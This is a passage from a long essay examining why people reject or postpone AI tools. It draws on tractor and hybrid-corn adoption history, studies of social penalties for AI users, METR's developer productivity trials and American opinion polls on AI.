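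Dinsmore's count was a poor measure of whether tractors were better than horses, because one tractor did the work of several horses and many farmers already owned healthy horses. Olmstead and Rhode treat the switch to tractors as a problem of replacing equipment. A farmer with a good team had reason to keep it for some years, even if a tractor would have been the better purchase for someone starting from nothing. The spread of tractors also affected the prices of horses and feed, which helps explain why earlier researchers found little difference in cost between tractors and horses.

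The horse lobby's verdict was therefore outdated, but carelessness or a bad first trial can't explain it. The lobby's members knew farm work well, and because they earned their living from horses, they had a reason to keep repeating figures that had once been true. They also had an argument that didn't depend on the tractor's performance. A farmer who gave up horses had to buy fuel and machinery instead of growing feed, and the Association blamed this for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s.

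Juma chose famous controversies, so the cases can't show how often people refuse a technology because of what they would lose. Juma suspects that unacknowledged economic interests often lie behind objections about morals, health or the environment. This suspicion is as hard to test as Kaye's suggestion that environmental objections to AI express a vaguer distrust. An illustrator can lose money to AI and also sincerely think it is morally wrong, and would probably mention the moral objection first.

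Self-interest also doesn't fully explain why people refuse to use AI tools, since it is a good reason to want a machine banned but a weaker one not to use it. A single illustrator who refuses to use image generators won't bring back lost commissions, and may lose more to illustrators who use them.

When sound films replaced the orchestras in movie theaters, the president of the American musicians' union put the number out of work at 10,000, Time reported. Musicians could not have saved the orchestras by individually refusing to make recordings, and audiences were willing to listen to recorded music, so in 1930 the union asked audiences to reject it. The union spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements in which a robot ground up instruments or wooed an unwilling muse, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. One advertisement used the word "music"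 in quotation marks for recorded music. Like the Luddites, the musicians were defending their wages and attacking the quality of the product.

### Losing work and losing its meaning

Visual artists are in a similar position today, and some of their customers reward them for refusing AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 99% disliked it, most of them strongly. Many clients, conventions and art directors don't accept AI images. One scientific illustrator wrote that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field, and a comics artist attracted some clients partly by not using AI.

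The artists' fears also suggest that they don't simply think AI is useless. Since 80% believed they were competing with it, at least 65% must both believe this and refuse to use it. One comics artist explained how both can make sense, writing that AI images "look like crap" but that part of the public doesn't seem to care.

Some of the artists had tried image generators in the early 2020s and given up. One had made several attempts at illustrations and short animations and never got a usable result, though that artist's judgment of the tools may now be outdated. Another stopped after learning that the companies had used artists' work without permission.

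These percentages don't describe all artists. Jiang and colleagues recruited most of them through social media, starting with the first author's contacts, and presented the survey as being about AI's effects on the workplace. They acknowledge this probably attracted people with strong complaints.

AI tools can threaten artists' sense of who they are as well as their income. Many people base part of that sense on their occupation and its skills, which sociologists call a professional identity. A tool can threaten this identity by doing the work that made someone an illustrator or a programmer. If AI took over an illustrator's tasks but their job and pay were guaranteed for life, they would have no reason to fear for their income, but an illustrator who loves to draw would still lose the part of the day they cared about.

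Nobody has run that experiment, but artists who don't make their living from art are a rough substitute. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists about refusing generative AI. Only one of them lived mainly from art, so lost income can't be the main reason for most of the others. Their main reason could instead be loss of meaning, moral objections or the views of their friends.

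Programmers don't always reject AI when it threatens their identity. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it introduced AI tools. Some felt they were losing their craft, and some found less meaning and satisfaction in their work. Others worried about answering for code a machine had written, or about an uncertain future. Yet Alami and colleagues found little opposition to adopting AI. When people used it less, the main reasons were compliance rules, tasks that didn't suit it and the pressure of ordinary work.

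The company promoted AI heavily, with "AI ambassadors" and a scale for employees to rate their own use, so some may have kept their opposition to themselves. Those who objected most could also have left. A large survey by Liang and colleagues, which Alami and colleagues cite, found that programmers who declined AI coding assistants often did so because they felt they were losing control over their code and because the output wasn't good enough.

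Fear of losing work can even push people towards AI. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) found that software professionals worried about whether their careers would last. Some felt pressure to keep adapting and repositioning themselves, while others saw AI as an opportunity. A programmer who expects AI to replace those who can't use it has good reason to learn it, but one who dreads losing the pleasure of programming has reason to avoid it, at least for the parts they enjoy. Surveys that ask only whether people feel "threatened by AI" will mix these two groups.

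### What colleagues think of people who use AI

The artists' fear of getting caught is a fear for their reputation, which can also deter people who have no objection to AI themselves. The best-known experiments on how using AI affects reputation are in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). Reif began studying the subject after employees at several organizations said they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, even though they had no problem with its output. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies.

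| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | Imagined using generative AI or an ordinary software tool at work | Those imagining AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool |
| 2 | 1,215 | Rated employees who had help from AI, help from a person, or no help | They rated AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent |
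| 3 | 1,718 | Chose whom to hire, with pay that depended on the person's performance | Managers who didn't use AI preferred candidates who didn't, while frequent users preferred daily users |
| 4 | 1,006 | Rated candidates for manual or digital tasks | AI users did worse for manual tasks but slightly better for digital tasks that suited AI |

The comparison with human help in the second study matters most, because it shows that participants marked people down for using AI, not just for needing help. In the third and fourth studies, the penalty depended on the judge and the task. But all the participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, and a manager who has watched someone work hard for ten years may not care that they now use a chatbot.

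Other experiments have measured the penalty. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictional family doctors. Compared with doctors who said they never used AI, they rated doctors who mentioned using it as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

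Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, recruited 491 people in Britain and gave each 40 pence that they could keep or spend on reducing a stranger's £1 bonus. The strangers had earned their bonuses by counting small pictures in a grid, and some had used answers from an AI. All had perfect scores, so they differed only in how much of the work they had done themselves. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus when the stranger had used AI for every answer, and less when the stranger had used it less.

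Part of that 36% may have nothing to do with AI, since some people in such games destroy money for no clear reason. Counting pictures is also pointless except as a test of effort, so using AI looked like skipping the job. An employer who needs a report usually wants the report, however little effort it took. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people were much less critical of using AI for code or schedules than for social tasks, where the effort shows that someone cares.

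### Hiding it, using it less and never trying it

Only one of these experiments shows that the harm to reputation changes how people work. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, to sort images into categories. Each freelancer gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator would help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay. Some freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

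Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when the evaluator could see, so they gave up correct answers, and perhaps a better-paid job, to avoid looking dependent on the AI. They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their good record made no difference.

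Their fear was realistic. When Almog later had returning freelancers evaluate each other, following the AI three more times lowered a person's rating slightly more than getting one more answer wrong did. The evaluators marked people down this way even though their own pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

Many people respond to the same fear by hiding their AI use, according to research that *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reviews. This secrecy can mislead people who haven't tried AI. Suppose ten colleagues try a chatbot and seven find it useful. If the other three all complain but only two of the seven admit to using it, a newcomer hears three bad reports and two good ones. The newcomer may reasonably conclude that the tool is no good, without being biased or having tried it carelessly. No one has measured how often this happens, but it would weaken one of the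 main ways people can correct an outdated verdict.

Denying AI use doesn't fully protect people either. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants took more money from people who said they hadn't used AI than from people whose records showed they hadn't.

However, only 14% of the American non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of judgment as a reason, or about 7% of all adults. The true share may be higher, because few people readily admit that they care what others think. But many of Pew's non-users are past retirement age and have no boss to judge them, and anyone can use a chatbot privately at home. Even among Almog's freelancers, whose pay was at stake, being watched reduced AI use by only about a seventh. Fear of judgment probably affects how much and how openly people use AI at work far more than whether they ever try it.

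### Sex, colleagues and party

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations that AI could easily affect, and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work in its first year. The gap in use remained when they compared men and women in the same occupation.

The gap between men and women in AI use doesn't appear everywhere. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a survey of about 1,000 British family doctors. Younger doctors and those in larger practices were more likely to use generative AI, but sex made no significant difference once age and practice size were taken into account. Among the doctors who used it, men were more likely than women to use it for referrals, notes after appointments and working out possible diagnoses. Neither result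 shows that women have a lower opinion of AI's capabilities than men do.

If using AI harms women's reputations more than men's, that could explain some of the difference. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that when people from lower-status groups use AI, others are more likely to think they are covering for incompetence. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and for older workers. But Reif and colleagues varied the age, sex and occupation of the employees they described and found about the same penalty for all. The doctor's characteristics also made little difference in the experiment with advertisements.

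Colleagues and employers also seem to influence use, though this is harder to prove. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that Americans use generative AI at work more than Europeans do, and that Bick and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in demographics, in the mix of companies and in how much employers encourage AI. Encouragement may lead people to use AI, but companies whose work suits AI also have more reason to encourage it. Any comparison between teams has the same problem, because teammates share tasks, rules and software. They may all reject a tool because it is bad at their work, not because they copy each other.

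*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied workers who had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Workers with more close colleagues who also had Copilot changed their working habits in much the same way as those with fewer. This finding is about what people do once they have a tool, so colleagues could still affect whether someone tries it.

In *AI Has an Image Problem*, software developer Brittany Ellich (2026) writes that opinions about AI have become "practically political beliefs", part of people's identity and therefore very hard to change. Ellich grew enthusiastic about AI during 2025, while friends and family outside the industry came to hate it.

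In the United States, opinions about AI have not followed party lines. When Pew asked in 2025 whether people were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned. Party loyalty is therefore a poor explanation for dislike of AI in general. The question did not cover whether people use AI or what they think it can do, and the percentages are not adjusted for occupation. Loyalty to a profession or a circle of friends is a more likely explanation, especially among artists, but artists also share clients, losses and much of the same evidence, so they could reach the same opinion without group loyalty.

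## When early rejection is the right judgement

Someone with no moral objection to AI, no job at risk and no disapproving friends can still turn it down because learning to use it seems a poor use of their time. An economist might defend that decision like this:

1. A tool that helps some people a great deal may do little for others.
2. Finding out costs time.
3. Most heavily promoted products turn out to be no use to any given person.
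4. If the tool is improving, it will be better and easier to learn later.
5. So many people should turn it down for now, some of them without trying it.

An unbiased person can be right to reject an AI tool that is useful to others, because the benefits of a new technology differ from person to person. That claim about benefits is the best-supported part of the argument, since economists have spent decades studying which farmers plant hybrid corn.

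### Seed that paid in some places and not in others

Zvi Griliches, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the same innovation as Ryan and Gross but compared whole regions instead of neighbors. In "Hybrid Corn" (1957), Griliches took yearly figures for the share of corn land under hybrid seed, by state and by smaller district, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

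K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b is how fast it gets there, and a moves the curve earlier or later in time (t). The share takes about 4.4/b years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Iowa's b was close to 1, so its farmers made the climb in about four years, before most farmers in Alabama had begun.

Companies had to breed different hybrids for different climates, and they started where they expected to sell the most seed. This explained much of why some regions began planting hybrid corn earlier than others. Where hybrid seed added more to farmers' incomes, it spread faster and was eventually used more widely. In 1940, companies had barely begun to sell hybrids suited to the South, so an Alabama farmer without hybrid corn wasn't necessarily stubborn.

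Profit didn't fully explain how quickly farmers adopted hybrids. Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus reported in 1959 that hybrid sorghum spread faster in parts of Kansas where farmers already grew hybrid corn than in parts where the sorghum was more profitable. Regional averages also can't show whether the individual farmers who held out had less to gain than their neighbors.

Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, studied why many Kenyan farmers don't plant hybrid maize even though it greatly raises average farm profits. Suri used repeated surveys of about 1,200 households, roughly three in ten of which switched between hybrid and ordinary seed from one survey to the next. Comparing the harvests of users and non-users would be misleading, because it assumes that both would gain equally from the seed. Suri instead used a statistical model in which the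 gain could differ between farmers and affect who chose to plant hybrid maize.

The farmers who kept switching between hybrid and non-hybrid seed gained almost nothing from the hybrid, so their choice made little difference. Another group gained from hybrid seed and used it. The farmers whose yields stood to rise the most did not use it, but they lived where poor infrastructure made the seed expensive to get. Suri concludes that the farmers' decisions look rational once costs are counted.

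This research shows that non-users had little to gain only after subtracting their costs, though people sometimes cite it without that qualification. The farmers with the highest potential yields needed a better road rather than persuasion that the seed was good. Their potential gains are also the least certain part of the result, since the model estimates what hybrid seed would do for people who never planted it.

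*Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* reports that the country's first maize hybrid spread faster than hybrids had in the American Corn Belt. But a hybrid released in 1986 was still the most popular decades later, although companies had brought out many others since. The same farmers could look eager or stubborn about new seed, depending on which hybrid a researcher asked about.

AI's benefits probably vary more than those of seed, because maize farmers all grow the same crop, while people could use AI for many kinds of work. Some people who avoid AI resemble the Kenyan farmers who gained nothing. Others resemble the farmers with bad roads, because they would benefit but face obstacles they can't easily remove. For example, a nurse who could save an hour of paperwork a day can't reasonably do so if the hospital offers no training and blocks the software.

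### Learning now or learning later

The claim that most promoted products disappoint is less certain. George Castellion and Stephen Markham reviewed the research in 2013 and put the failure rate of new products at around 40%, well below the 80% or more that businesspeople often cite. Commercial failure is also an imperfect measure of disappointment, because a product can succeed by pleasing one household in twenty while the other nineteen are right not to buy it.

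Companies advertise bad products about as enthusiastically as good ones, so an advertisement should hardly change what anyone believes about a product. In December 2022, when most of what people heard about ChatGPT was excitement, "it's probably another fad" was a sensible guess. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people were using it every week, and most doubters could ask a colleague who did similar work about it. Someone who still judges it by past fads is ignoring better evidence.

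Even someone who is sure a tool will be useful may do better to wait. Suppose the tool takes 20 hours to learn now but will take only 8 in a year, when it will also be better.

| Hours gained or lost | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | −20 | −8 |
| Saved in the first year | +10 | 0 |
| Saved in the second year | +30 | +30 |
| Total | +20 | +22 |

Waiting is better here because it cuts learning time by 12 hours and gives up only 10 hours of savings. If the tool saved 15 hours in the first year, starting now would be better by three hours. So people with the most to gain should start early, while people with a little to gain should often wait, even though both would eventually benefit.

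Some early lessons in using chatbots have lost their value. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised a model's score on one test from 17.7% to 78.7%. Newer models work through problems at length without being told to, so people who never learned the trick lost nothing. Most users also seem to improve little with practice, so missing a year of it matters less.

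Other lessons last longer, such as knowing which answers to check. Waiting does little harm only if people eventually look again. In the short term, people who are waiting behave the same as people who have rejected the tools for good, but someone who decided to wait in 2023 and hasn't looked since has rejected them for good without noticing.

### The assumption that everyone should adopt

Everett Rogers, who popularized the five stages of adoption, criticized his own field for its pro-innovation bias, the assumption that people ought to adopt an innovation and that those who refuse it are mistaken. One embarrassing example came from his own doctoral research. In 1954, he interviewed an Iowa farmer who refused weed sprays, chemical fertilizers and the other new products on his list because, the farmer said, the neighbors' chemicals were killing songbirds and earthworms. Agricultural experts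 had recommended everything on the list, so Rogers gave him the lowest score for innovativeness and classified him as a laggard. Decades later, Rogers recognized that the man had been an organic farmer ahead of his time.

Rogers attributed the pro-innovation bias in diffusion research partly to funding, since organizations that want an innovation to spread often pay for the research. Successful innovations are also easier to study because they have plenty of users to interview, while those that everybody refuses leave few traces. Researchers who study "barriers to adoption" of AI have already assumed that people would adopt it if nothing stood in the way.

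A bias towards new things could still be useful if it made people explore more. *Evaluating the New* (Baumann and Martignoni, 2011) tested this with simulated firms. Each firm faced a set of yes-or-no decisions whose payoffs depended on one another. Each period, it considered changing one decision and did so if the change looked like an improvement. Some firms overrated new options and others underrated them.

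In one model, firms with a slight bias towards new options did better in the long run when decisions were complex and the environment was stable. Without that bias, a firm can get stuck with an arrangement that no single change would improve, even though several changes together would. A strong bias did serious damage, and under most other conditions firms did best by judging new options accurately. This is only a model, but AI in the 2020s is hardly a stable environment, so the findings give little support to the advice that companies should adopt AI first and work out why later.

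Sociologists have a stricter rule against this bias. In 1976, David Bloor argued that they should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, and in 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker extended the rule to technology. Under this rule, historians shouldn't say that one bicycle succeeded because it worked and another failed because of prejudice. Whether the Victorian high-wheeled bicycle "worked" depended on what the rider wanted. Young men admired it partly because it was dangerous, while many women and older men thought it unsafe.

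Under this rule, anyone who explains one programmer's refusal to use AI by identity and group loyalty should consider whether another's enthusiasm has the same causes. The rule doesn't make the two programmers equally right. If one says that AI will finish a job in an hour and the other says it can't, they can test the claim by giving AI the job.

### Hundreds of millions of users, few of them daily

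In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans takes people's lack of interest as evidence about the product. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but most hadn't made it a daily habit and only 5% paid for it. Four-fifths of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans reasons that people who can't think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day haven't had their lives changed by it.

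OpenAI uses the term "capability gap" for the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects that the phrase is a way to avoid admitting weak product-market fit, meaning that the product doesn't meet a strong enough need for people to keep using it. In 2025, Evans had asked whether the gap was "a time problem or a product problem". If it is a product problem, a better model may not help, because people might not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot might be the wrong form for what they need.

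Evans's explanation fits the many non-users in Kaye's survey who said they had no use for a chatbot. It also makes the seller responsible for showing what a product is for, which is normal in business, since people don't usually blame customers who can't imagine a use for a new kitchen gadget.

But how often people use something is a poor measure of its worth to them. Most people see a doctor only a few times a year, and that doesn't mean medicine lacks product-market fit. Evans's evidence is strong against the claim that chatbots have already transformed everyday life, but much weaker as evidence that they aren't useful. Message counts have also become less informative as agents have spread, because one request to an agent can start hours of work.

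### A tool that nobody can quite trust

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes a harsher case in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025). Marcus grants that large language models have some uses and are much better than they were, but objects that they remain unreliable in ways users can't predict. In December 2022, Marcus listed seven faults to expect in GPT-4, including invented facts and startlingly stupid errors, and says that every model since has had the same ones. Marcus suggests that in many fields, answers might be 80% correct and 20% absurd. A programmer who tests everything can tolerate that, but it is unacceptable for someone who needs to rely on an answer.

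A tool that is sometimes wrong can still save time if its answers are quick enough to check. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and a chatbot gets it right 80% of the time. The user has to ask, check the answer, and do the whole task by hand if the answer is wrong.

| Asking and checking | Average time at 80% correct | Average time at 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
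| 25 minutes | 31 minutes | 26.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 31.5 minutes |

A programmer who can run a test in a moment is in the top row and saves most of the half hour even with the worse model. A historian who has to look up every source may be in the bottom row, where even a perfect model would save no time unless the historian trusted it enough to stop checking. The historian could therefore be right to call a model useless even if the programmer is right to call the same model wonderful.

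Marcus also cites a much-quoted MIT study in which 95% of companies got no return from their AI projects. That figure applied to custom-built company tools. In the same study, about 40% of trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use. His other evidence includes a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. Another survey found that daily use at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% over a year. These figures support the claim that demand was disappointing in 2025, but by 2026 about a quarter of American adults were using chatbots every day, for work or anything else.

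#### What models can do in late 2026

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at programming. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

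*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

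As of late 2026, the claim that AI is useless to everyone is false. Marcus never made that claim, though many people who quote skeptics like him do. "Useless to me" is still a reasonable thing for many people to say, and METR's results suggest who they are. Models have improved most where a computer can check the answer, so a programmer's verdict from 2023 is probably far out of date. Someone who spends the day deciding which of several defensible plans to follow may find that their 2023 verdict is still mostly right.

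### Developers who thought they were faster

People who like AI also misjudge it, and the best evidence comes from an experiment on expert programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. One, Domenic Denicola, was working on jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

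The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Outsiders did no better at predicting the result. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who expected average time savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the real times (.64 with AI and .59 without). They could tell which jobs were long and which were short, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

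The developers were slowed down partly because they knew their projects so well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they were slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its own tests suit someone new to a project, while real work usually depends on things that only an insider knows. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well have helped on small or unfamiliar projects. With only 16 developers in the study, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

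A programmer who tried AI tools on a familiar project in early 2025, found them a waste of time and gave up would have been right, even though nearly every expert would have disagreed. Most of the developers in the trial kept using Cursor, and time savings can't explain why. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to like it.

#### The sequel that enthusiasts avoided

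METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the new recruits. Both results could be due to chance, since the plausible ranges ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second.

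METR doesn't trust these figures, because the people keenest on AI tended to stay out of the study or withhold tasks from it. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Anthropic's usage data had the opposite problem, because the dissatisfied users had already left.

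METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than it measured. That is plausible, but the conclusion rests partly on developers' beliefs about which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial showed those beliefs were badly wrong. The change in the returning developers is better evidence, because the same kind of people, tested in much the same way, went from a 19% loss of time to an 18% saving in less than a year.

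Self-reported gains have kept rising too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, for the increase in the value of their work. Speed can rise without adding much value if people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building a polished dashboard that a project doesn't need. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more in value. It could inspect public work from only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

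### Asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56

Expert programmers on huge projects are an unusual group, but ordinary people also overestimate how much time AI saves them on very small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,691 Americans, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a misspelled word and writing a thank-you message. People expected a chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could have been chance, and on the easier versions it made people 10 seconds slower. They accurately predicted how long they would take without AI, but with it they took twice as long as they expected.

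People spent longer typing the request (49 seconds) than reading the reply (38 seconds). The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, but a better model would do little to reduce typing time. People used AI on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted that they themselves would use it on 33%.

Using AI didn't teach people that they could do easy tasks faster without it. In Yu and colleagues' third experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two by themselves. The people who had used AI were also less likely to realize that working alone was faster. The experiment measured this only within a single session, and the online workers who took part may have had little reason to hurry or do well.

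A companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the mistake. AI saved people 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no time on the easy ones, but they said it reduced their effort on both. They may have mistaken ease for speed, as the developers perhaps did. Experience with AI made no difference to how far they misjudged the time saved. On one logic puzzle, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by almost two, largely because the chatbot's explanation was hard to follow.

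Someone who tries a chatbot on a few trivial questions and decides it isn't worth the effort is right about those questions, and judges its value for them better than many regular users do. But they would be wrong to assume it isn't worth using for a job that takes all afternoon.

### Which error is larger

Researchers have measured how far enthusiasts misjudge the time AI saves them. The developers in the first METR trial were off by about 39 percentage points, and Yu and colleagues' participants were off by 48 seconds on tasks that took about a minute and a half. Nobody has comparable figures for people who reject AI. Researchers have asked them for their reasons, but haven't compared how much time they think AI would save them with how much it does.

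Experts do sometimes underestimate AI. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The measurement was rough, however, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. But Cotra follows AI for a living and was wrong about what models can do, which is different from being wrong about one's own work.

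METR's first trial is the only study METR knows of that compared people's estimates of AI's effect with a field experiment on the same people. All 16 developers in it had agreed to use AI, so none were rejecters. A study of both errors would need to recruit people who refuse AI as well as people who love it, have everyone predict their times, and assign tasks at random. It would be hard to run because the enthusiasts would drop out of the half without AI, as they did in METR's second experiment, and the objectors would drop out of the half with it.

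The hot stove effect suggests that underestimates should last longer than overestimates, but METR's developers don't fit this pattern well. They used AI for weeks and still believed it was saving them time. Overestimates can also last when nobody times the work, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, whereas BeanFest players saw the loss from a bad bean at once.

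METR's two experiments give a rough idea of how much time rejecting AI can save or lose. In early 2025, using AI would have added about 5.7 hours to a developer's 30 hours of such tasks a week, so the developer would have been right to refuse it. By late 2025, if the 18% saving is real, the same developer could have refused AI for the same reasons and lost about 5.4 hours a week.

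## Whether using AI changes people's opinion of it

If most people who dislike AI are judging it by an old or careless trial, they should like it more as they use it more. Public opinion should also have improved, since AI tools have gotten better and millions of people have started using them.

It isn't obvious which opinion of AI should improve with use, though. A person can find a chatbot useful and still expect AI to do society more harm than good.

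### More users but no more optimists

In 2024, 33% of American adults said they had ever used a chatbot, and by February 2026, 49% said they used one, according to Pew Research Center. The rise was probably larger than these figures show, because the 2024 figure included people who had quit. Yet in 2026 only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. In 2024, 17% expected a positive effect, though Pew's question that year was about AI's effect on the United States (The Next Web, 2026).

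Most chatbot users think chatbots make them more productive. In the 2026 survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so these figures are roughly 61% and 10% of users. At least 14% of adults must feel that chatbots make them more productive without expecting AI to be good for society, which is nearly half of everyone who feels more productive.

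In a longer series of surveys, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The decline up to 2025 could have suggested that familiarity was improving people's opinion of AI. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans also became less likely to say that AI does worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). Their opinion of what AI can do has improved slightly since 2023, but their opinion of its effects has not. The five-step explanation is mainly about people who underrate the tools, so polls about harm to society are a poor test of it.

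Survey results also depend on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. But many people choose a middle option when one is offered. When Pew asked in June 2026 whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. The ratio of concerned to excited was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

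ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll, 57% of respondents thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% called it good and 49% called it bad.

### Young people use it most and like it least

Adults under 30 have the highest rate of chatbot use of any age group, but 65% of them called AI bad for society in the ABC News poll, compared with 53% of adults 40 and over. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of under-30s in Pew's June survey were more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points since 2021.

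Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. Just over half used AI at least weekly, about the same as in 2025, but their feelings about it had worsened.

| AI makes me feel | Everyone, 2025 | Everyone, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
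| Anxious | About the same | 42% | 28% | 60% |

People who use AI daily have a much higher opinion of it than people who never use it. Experience improving people's opinions could explain this gap, but so could people who are angry about AI avoiding it.

The changes over time are harder to explain by bad trials. Among daily users, who can't be judging a version from two years ago, excitement fell by 18 points in a year and hope by 11. Their anger barely changed. Average anger across the whole group rose by nine points, and daily users make up 22% of the group, so anger among everyone else must have risen by about 12 points.

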